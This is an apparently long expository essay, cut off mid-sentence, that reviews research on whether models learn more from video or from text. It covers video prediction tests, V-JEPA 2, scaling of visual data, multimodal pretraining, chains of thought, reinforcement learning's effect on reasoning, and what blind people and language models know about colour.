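The models were nearly perfect at speeds and sizes within the range they had trained on. Outside it, their errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither larger models nor more data fixed this. The models seemed to copy the most similar example they had seen instead of applying a physical law. A model trained on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square, because it matched examples by colour before shape. The models were better at new combinations of familiar objects. As the variety of combinations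 in training increased tenfold, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%.

A language model trained on a narrow set of sentences might fail in a similar way, so the experiment doesn't show that physical laws are harder to learn from video than from text. But someone who reads that a ball keeps its speed unless something acts on it has a rule that covers every speed. A model trained only on videos of balls has to infer that rule, and it can reach a very low loss without doing so.

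Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in 2025, gives a model the beginning of a real video of an event, such as liquid pouring or objects colliding, and has it generate the rest. The researchers filmed every event twice, and a score of 100 means that a prediction matches the real outcome as closely as the two recordings match each other. At first, the best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, so a model can evidently make realistic-looking videos without getting the physics right.

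A model called MAGI-1 scored 56 when given several opening frames and 30 when given only one, its developers reported in April 2025. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, which limits how well any model could do.

### What a pixel loss rewards

One explanation for these weaknesses is LeCun's point that much of the detail in a video is unpredictable. Suppose a glass breaks, and a white shard comes to rest on one of ten pixels of a dark floor, each equally likely. If white is 1 and dark is 0, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.1 for all ten pixels, which looks like a faint smear. Its error is

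0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9

A model that doesn't know the glass will break predicts an empty floor, which gives an error of 1. Learning that glasses break therefore removes only a tenth of the error. If the shard could land on any of 1,000 pixels, learning this would remove only a thousandth.

Modern generators avoid the smear by producing one possible outcome instead of the average, but unpredictable detail still dominates their training. For example, Tong and colleagues trained a model to take a frame mixed with random noise and estimate the difference between the frame and the noise. The loss is the squared error of this estimate, and some of that error comes from details the model could never work out. Image GPT gave a probability to each possible pixel value, as a language model does with words, so its training didn't favor a smear. It still needed far more computing power than a method that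 didn't predict pixels.

Tong and colleagues tested the explanation by changing what the model had to predict while keeping the data and computing power the same. One target was a compressed version of the picture that a program could turn back into pixels. Another was the output of SigLIP 2, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers that mostly reflect what the picture shows. Switching to SigLIP 2 raised a score for following detailed descriptions from 0.47 to 0.57.

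SigLIP 2 was trained on captioned pictures, which could explain the gain. But encoders trained without captions also did better than compressed pixels, so abstraction seems to help even when it doesn't come from language. Models using raw pixels generated worse pictures than those using SigLIP 2, but the difference was comparatively small when the models answered questions about pictures. The choice of target therefore seems to matter less for understanding pictures than for generating them.

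### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun's remedy is joint-embedding prediction, which replaces the pixels with an abstract summary. Meta's V-JEPA 2 minimises this loss:

L = ‖ P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y) ‖₁

x is a video with some parts hidden, and y is the complete video. The encoder E turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and the predictor P uses them to predict the lists for the hidden parts, whose positions are Δ. Ē is a second encoder that supplies the correct lists. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct lists, over the hidden parts only.

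In the broken glass example, the summary could record that there are shards on the floor but leave out where they landed. The model could then predict the summary with almost no error, and everything it learned about glass breaking would improve its prediction.

But there is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders gave the same list for every video, P could always predict it and the loss would be zero, though the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by making Ē a slowly changing copy of E:

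new Ē = τ × old Ē + (1 − τ) × E

The equation applies to the encoders' parameters, and τ is slightly below 1. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the loss but never adjusts Ē directly. In practice this works well to prevent collapse, where both encoders produce the same constant output for every input, but it doesn't rule it out. Another approach, VICReg, adds a penalty when the numbers in the lists barely vary from one input to another.

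Even without collapse, the loss favours whatever is predictable, which may differ from what people care about. In footage from Levine's window, a steadily drifting cloud is easier to predict than a pedestrian who suddenly steps off the kerb. So although joint-embedding prediction solves the problem of noise, it could keep the cloud and drop the pedestrian.

The best evidence for the method comes from tests of intuitive physics. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of videos, one of which contained something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which video produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video about 98% of the time on one such test, while models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video did better than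 chance. However, when Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, it also released a harder intuitive physics test. People scored nearly perfectly on it, but current video models scored at or near chance.

When V-JEPA 2 plans for a robot, it predicts a summary of the result of each of many possible movements and picks the movement whose summary is closest to that of a picture of the goal. A robot arm controlled this way picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in about 65%. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, took about four minutes per movement and never completed the task.

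V-JEPA 2 is also good at recognising actions. According to the abstract reproduced by Language Log, it identified 77.3% of the movements in a large collection of short clips, and it was better than specialised models at anticipating what somebody would do next in a kitchen. It could answer questions about videos only after Meta connected it to a language model. So joint-embedding prediction has produced better understanding of video, but the ability to discuss videos still came from text.

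### How much data vision needs

Vision may also lag because it needs more data as models grow. The best amount of data for a computing budget C grows as C^b, and the best model size as C^(1−b). In the dense models of Tong and colleagues, which use all their parameters on every token, b was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. The best amount of data therefore grows with model size N as follows:

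language: N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13

vision: N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

The amount of visual data needed per unit of text grows as about N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. This ratio is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with one billion, and 51 times as high for a model with a trillion. A developer training one dense model on both text and visual data would have to give it too little visual data or waste computing power on extra text.

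Mixture-of-experts models reduce this conflict. They contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have many more parameters without using more computing power on each token. In one model with 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, most experts came to specialise in text, even though training encouraged equal use of all of them.

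| Type of model | b for language | b for vision | Rise in relative need at 100 billion parameters | At a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 14-fold | 51-fold |
| Mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | about 5-fold | about 10-fold |

The figures for the rise in the last row come from applying the same formula to the mixture-of-experts exponents, counting only the parameters used for each token. The gap between the exponents halves, but the relative need at a trillion parameters falls by about four-fifths.

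Other measurements don't show the same gap. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, which also used mixtures of experts, b was about 0.35 for text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for multimodal data. The two studies' values for text alone differ by 0.24, far more than the difference between text and vision in either study. The 51-fold figure also comes from extending a curve fitted to small models across several orders of magnitude. It is good evidence that vision can need a different balance of data and model size than text, but not of how large the difference will be in the largest models.

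If vision needs so much more data, today's visual training may have stopped too early. This would support the view that text is just one kind of data among many, because the remedy would be more video and computing power rather than more human explanation.

### Training one model on both

Training a model on both text and visual data can show whether learning from one helps with the other. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. The model given uncaptioned video predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model, but those given captioned pictures predicted it worse. The captions probably caused the harm, since it was greater when they were less like the web text.

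Adding video didn't impair language learning, but it barely improved it either, even though it doubled the amount of training. Video was much more useful for visual tasks. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of video answered questions about pictures better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of those questions alone. Video also helped more than text or captioned pictures when the model had to predict what a robot would see after moving.

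Under a fixed computing budget, adding pictures to the training data makes a model worse at predicting text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimates that a model trained on three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens needs about 17% more total computing power to predict text as well as a text-only model.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, found that text helps vision much more than generating images helps language. The researchers kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of web text. Every measure of visual ability improved, with especially large gains on questions that required outside knowledge or reading text in a picture. The model also got better at generating pictures without being given a description, so the improvement wasn't only from following instructions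 better.

Adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data to 50 billion tokens of text had little effect on the model's language ability and did little to improve its answers to questions about pictures. Training the model to describe pictures improved the pictures it generated but made it slightly worse at language.

These experiments used SigLIP 2 to encode the pictures, so some knowledge from captions was present before training began. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the main comparisons with raw pixels. Text still improved every visual measure, and image generation still had little effect on language, so the caption-trained encoder can't be the main reason for the asymmetry. But the raw-pixel models still learned from captioned pictures. Most of the visual tests also required them to read a question or a description, so more practice with text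 was bound to help.

Not all of the benefit seems to come from what people wrote. Made-up words, each consisting of one letter repeated a few times, reduced the loss for generating pictures by more than web text did. With raw pixels, this meaningless text reduced the loss by 2.2% for pictures with descriptions and 2.8% for pictures without. Plain coloured rectangles also made the model better at predicting text, while real photographs and video made it slightly worse.

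The paper suggests that an easy task in one modality helps the other without competing for the network's capacity. This resembles the head start that models got from training on brackets and cellular automata. But meaningless text contains no knowledge, so it can hardly explain the gains on questions that require knowledge.

Generating images may also teach more than standard tests reveal. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects and removed one concept from one of the tasks. A model that had drawn yellow objects but never read or answered anything about them could not answer questions about yellow. When such questions were added to its training, it learned faster than a model that had never seen yellow. For several colours and shapes, average accuracy during retraining was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Drawing had apparently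 taught the model something about the concept that it could not yet connect to words.

Developers also often train a language model first and add pictures later, which may explain some of the visual weaknesses of current multimodal models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that, with total training fixed at a trillion tokens, most visual abilities declined steadily the longer researchers waited to introduce pictures. Models that had started with more text also gave less attention to the image and relied more on what they had learned from language.

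Vision might still help language when text is scarce, as it is for children. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on only 100 million words. Replacing half of the ordinary text with captioned pictures lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3.8 percentage points. In one type of model, using the captions without the pictures lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Restoring the pictures recovered an average of 1.9 points, but with only three runs, the true effect of the pictures could be anywhere from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4. Each picture was reduced to a single list of numbers, which leaves out most of what a child would see.

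### Image encoders with and without captions

If captions supply abstractions that pictures lack, an encoder trained with captions should learn more from the same pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this seem likely. It was trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online, learning to match the pictures and captions in each batch. Given only the category names, it could then sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories with about 76% accuracy, which matched a well-known network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

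Matching captions also encourages the encoder to ignore detail. It can match an image to the caption "a dog on a beach" without representing the position of every wave, because the caption's author has already chosen what to leave out. In joint-embedding prediction, the model has to learn what to leave out without a caption.

But part of CLIP's advantage came from the amount and variety of its data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, by David Fan and colleagues, caption-free encoders with billions of parameters caught up with caption-trained ones when both learned from the same pictures. Tong and colleagues compared encoders with only about 300 to 400 million parameters, and the caption-trained SigLIP 2 did best. Captions may therefore mainly help a smaller network learn what a larger one can learn from pictures alone.

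Fan and colleagues also found that image encoders trained without captions could learn to read charts and documents, and did so better when the training pictures contained more writing. So these encoders still learned from human writing, in the pictures themselves.

A small amount of text can help train an image model even when the text describes no particular picture. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained image classifiers on ordinary labels plus one written description of each category. A language model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the classifier had to make its representations of two pictures about as similar as the descriptions of their categories. The descriptions supply information that the labels lack, such as that wolves are more like huskies than like teapots.

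| Test | Network | Labels only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | ResNet18 | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 categories | ResNet18 | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 100 categories | ResNet50 | 71.5% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 100 categories | Vision transformer | 54.8% | 56.2% |

The descriptions added no facts about any individual picture, so the gains must have come from the relations between categories or from a more general effect of the extra training target. The benefit was small where the classifier was already accurate, and it varied with the network's design. On the same 100 categories, descriptions added 9.1 percentage points for ResNet50 but only 1.4 for the vision transformer.

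## Written explanations as a source of reasoning in language models

The written descriptions that helped image classifiers only described how categories relate. The web has much fuller explanations, including worked homework problems, proofs, computer code and arguments about nearly everything. A language model that learns to predict the next line of many worked solutions might also learn to solve new problems. If so, this would help explain why text led to broader abilities than silent footage, which rarely shows anyone's reasoning. Reasoning here means reaching an answer through intermediate steps. A chain of thought is a written record of those steps that a model produces before its answer.

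### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved calculating expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slopes of lines, and solving simple equations.

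The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Doing this millions of times would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the change mathematically from the trained model. A score of 0.1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 0.1, making the answer about 10% more probable. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million documents, which contained about 2.5 billion tokens of the models' training data.

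Factual answers often depended on documents that stated them. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained answers to individual steps, so the models had apparently been trained on these answers without being influenced much by them.

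A document that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to calculate a slope, either with an equation or in code. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents.

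This is good evidence that models learn procedures from text, at least for school mathematics. But the 2.5 billion tokens were only a sample of the training data, and the sample could have missed documents with a much stronger influence on reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the top documents were so relevant to the questions.

Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the training data. Other sources of code were overrepresented by a factor of about two. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less probable, so its effect was mixed. Because a program can carry out a procedure without explaining it, the importance of code fits Byrnes's argument from imitation at least as well as the idea that models learn from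 explanations.

### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that steps help because training data is local: each document covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the two facts may not appear together on either page. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can combine them by first writing that the capital is Paris.

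Suppose a model was trained on leaflets about how often dropped glasses break on different floors, and hospital reports about how often people cut themselves on broken glass. No document covers both floors and cuts.

| Known from | Situation | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | glass dropped on tile | it breaks | 0.80 |
| Leaflets | glass dropped on carpet | it breaks | 0.10 |
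| Hospital reports | glass broke | somebody gets cut | 0.30 |
| Hospital reports | glass stayed whole | somebody gets cut | 0.02 |

If the floor affects cuts only by breaking the glass, the model can work out the risk on tile by adding up the two possibilities:

P(cut | tile) = P(cut | broke) × P(broke | tile) + P(cut | whole) × P(whole | tile)

= 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.244

The same sum for carpet gives 0.048. A model whose training text never mentions floors and cuts together will tend to give the overall rate of cuts if it has to answer immediately. If half the glasses fall on each kind of floor, that rate is 0.146, which is too low for tile and about three times the correct rate for carpet.

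A single chain of thought does not produce the full sum, because the model has to write down one outcome. On tile, eight chains out of ten would state that the glass broke and estimate the risk at 0.30. The other two would estimate it at 0.02. Only the average over many chains approaches 0.244, so Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten chains for each estimate.

They proved that steps reduce this kind of error in a simplified case, where each variable directly affects only the next and training shows only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small language models on artificial records of 100 linked variables. Steps helped when the records were local, meaning that each showed a few variables that strongly affected one another, but made little difference when each record showed nearly every variable. When the records grouped weakly related variables, the models never learned reliable steps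 to combine. Local records also made learning more efficient, since a model that answered directly needed over three times as much training, on nearly complete records, to become as accurate.

These records were only lists of related facts, with no worked solutions. A chain of thought is another list of that kind, so a model may be able to reason in steps without training on anyone else's reasoning, provided its data links the right facts.

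Other kinds of data are local too. Prystawski and colleagues point out that people see and hear only what is near them, and a camera records only what is in front of it. But writers usually mention things together because they are related, while a frame from Levine's window shows a pedestrian under an unrelated cloud. Video may therefore be closer to the records that grouped unrelated variables, although the study did not test it.

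### The thinking that authors leave out

Mathematicians rarely include their failed attempts in a published proof. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues describe web text as the compressed result of much longer thinking, and suggest that this may be one reason models need so much text. If they are right, text that presents only finished thinking has a disadvantage as training data, because writers leave out many of the steps a learner could use.

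One of their examples asks for the larger of two consecutive perfect squares that differ by 35. The answer is 324. Someone who sees only the question and the answer doesn't learn that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so 2n + 1 = 35, n = 17, and the larger square is 18² = 324.

Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, add the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage in 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They then continued training TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the expanded text for 8 billion tokens.

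| Material for the extra training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of pages without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases in several styles | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Reconstructed thoughts helped more than about 17 times as much original text. GPT-4o-mini was much better at math than TinyLlama, so some of the improvement must have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. But the model also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less. Keeping the thoughts separate from the passages they explained also seems to have mattered. When the researchers mixed thoughts and unrelated passages as ordinary text, the scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K.

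In a second experiment, TinyLlama wrote the thoughts itself after learning from a smaller set by GPT-4o-mini. It proposed four thoughts for each passage, and the program picked one at random, using these weights:

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

X is the passage and Z is a proposed thought. p(Z) is how probable the thought is given what came before, p(X | Z) is how probable the passage is given the thought, and q(Z | X) is how likely the model was to propose the thought. If two thoughts have the same p(Z) and q(Z | X), but one makes the passage three times as probable, the program is three times as likely to pick that one. The published text is therefore a check on the reconstruction, although a thought can make a passage probable without being what its author was thinking. Performance improved over at least three rounds of writing thoughts and retraining on them.

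Other researchers have extended the method. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated thinking to general training text and reports especially large gains on reasoning tasks, in experiments with up to 100 billion training tokens. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs the plan behind finished software, the order in which somebody might have written the files, and the use of tools along the way. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) adds a plan and deliberations between the sections of research papers.

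TinyLlama's gains support the idea that explanation makes text valuable, since the model learned more when more explanation was added to the same pages. The gains fit less well with the idea that the web already contains all the thinking a model needs. Still, GPT-4o-mini had learned largely from text, so people must have written down enough of their reasoning for a model to fill in much of the rest.

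### Habits that have to come first

When authors write up their reasoning, they tend to leave out how they checked results and abandoned bad approaches. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model needs these habits before reinforcement learning can improve its reasoning.

The test was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, they can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of about three billion parameters started with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

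Before this training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. So the researchers briefly trained Llama on Countdown attempts that showed these habits, generated with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen. Attempts of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help, but attempts that showed the habits and ended in a wrong answer worked just as well as correct ones. This fits the earlier argument that whether people thought while writing may matter more than whether they thought correctly.

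Gandhi and colleagues also searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. They selected pages that showed the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Training on only 8.3 million tokens of this material was enough for Llama to match Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits brought little improvement.

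The two sets shared a format and a subject, so this comparison is strong evidence that the reasoning shown in a text affects what a model can learn later. However, the researchers measured the effect only on Countdown, and the experiment doesn't show where Qwen's own habits came from.

Changing a model's pretraining has a similar effect. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to a mixture of 50 billion, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's results on competition problems by substantially more. Making the model four times as large instead raised its starting score but hardly increased the gain from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, in artificial reasoning tasks, using part of a fixed computing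 budget for an intermediate stage of training beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model could already do, a model's reasoning must come almost entirely from earlier training, most of it on text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is:

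pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Its average success rate is 1% with one attempt per problem and about 92% with 256. Reinforcement learning might raise the chance to 50% for one problem and lower it to zero for the other. The trained model's average success rate is then 25% with one attempt but only 50% with 256.

Real models followed a similar pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest word problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for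 24 out of 25. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. These solutions came from a program rather than people, but the result suggests that worked reasoning can teach a model things it would rarely or never find by trial and reward.

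Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's token choices. They compared a four-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% on its first attempt and the trained version 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

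The base model could evidently write most of a good solution. But the few remaining choices may be the hard part, because each one affects everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues could not get the same benefit by having the base model write words like "Wait" by fixed rules.

Bansal and colleagues dispute the idea that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do. They applied it to a one-billion-parameter model at different points in pretraining. When the model had seen only 4 billion tokens of text, reinforcement learning could raise its accuracy on primary-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed. It also increased the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. That number fell only when the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions, so they attribute the narrowing to the imitation stage.

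This does not fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts, since some base models in the 2025 study overtook the trained ones only after more than 32 attempts.

Improving a model's existing skills can also produce what looks like a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes simple steps more reliable until the model can join them into solutions it previously could not reach. If a solution has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time.

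Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when this works, using two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying both in that order turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. The models had to carry out sequences of two to four operations. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on its first attempt:

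| Training before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

Being able to perform both operations was not enough for this model, because it never produced a full solution for the training to reward. Gemma, a small Google model, did learn from the two operations alone, reaching 47.6%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems when given 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, about one success in 21,000 attempts was apparently enough to start the learning.

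Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. This fits the earlier point that pretraining on text makes the model's first successes possible, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them. These experiments used fairly small models, and the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 show that later training and search can go far beyond anything people had written down.

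### Training with little human data, or none

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The model learned to pause and reconsider its own work, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and many others call its "aha moment". The "zero" refers only to the missing stage of worked solutions, as DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on text. Yue and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such reflection already occurs in base models.

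*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human-written problems as well. A language model generates small programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check them. The model then has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. However, the method requires a pretrained language model, and a model that can already write programs has learned from a great deal of human code.

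Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, began by training a network from scratch, without any human text, on strings of letters that a program had rewritten according to fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right letter. On harder problems, the network could not fit every step into its 256-token limit, so it needed shortcuts.

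During reinforcement learning, the network first became better at single steps and later began to combine several, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Before this training, it had solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied the invalid steps they contained.

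So a model can develop new multi-step strategies without reading any human writing. But its pretraining data consisted entirely of valid steps, each following from another, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the strategies it developed depended on how that data was organised. A program could generate suitable data because the researchers had written down every rule of this small world. Nobody has such a list of rules for medicine, law or history, and the closest substitute is what people have written about how they reached their conclusions.

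## What text conveys about the perceived world and what it omits

People also write about what they see, hear and touch. If their writing contains perception they have already processed, someone who has never seen should be able to learn much about the visual world from it. Researchers have tested this with people born blind and with language models trained mainly or only on text.

### What people born blind know about appearance

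Blind people understand colour better than the philosopher John Locke suggested. He argued that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that only physical things have colours and that people need their eyes to detect them. Blind adults also know that orange is more like red than like blue.

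In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) investigated where such knowledge comes from by comparing 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results.

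| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described their piles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The score in the last column is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones. Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, but they should have agreed most about it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers. Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

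The participants' mistakes support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks' scales are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said sharks have them, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

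Blind participants knew less about differences within a group of similar animals. Fifteen of the 20 ranked elephants as bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as bigger than cows.

Another explanation for the poor result on colour comes from Locke. A blind person has felt round things, so the word "round" refers to something they have experienced, but "white" does not. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. People may also seldom mention the colours of animals, though Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for that. In a reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours.

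Blind people can understand how colour works without knowing the colour of a particular thing. In one study, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. But according to the US National Eye Institute (2021), blind people understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

### Counting the colours of a fairy-tale book

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of understanding by asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and the maker had a reason to make only one object in each pair colourful.

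Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher estimates for the objects that were meant to be colourful. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. GPT-4's estimates correlated at an average of 0.50 with both blind and sighted people's.

The differences within pairs are a stricter test because they remove the effect of shape. On this test, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (a correlation of 0.60), but its agreement with sighted people (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.51. With only 30 pairs, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some of what sighted people know about colourful objects comes from looking at them and is missing from what they say.

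GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals with a phrase beginning "Most I've seen". It had evidently learned how sighted people justify such answers, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 is a fair test of what a model can learn from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, but Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, say that OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images. There is less doubt about earlier models.

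### Colour and sound in language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the arrangement of colours inside three such models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They put colour words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and measured how similarly a model represented 18 common colour words. They then compared these similarities with a standard map of colour perception, using this formula:

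similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Here d is the distance between two colours on the map. Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and colours 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08.

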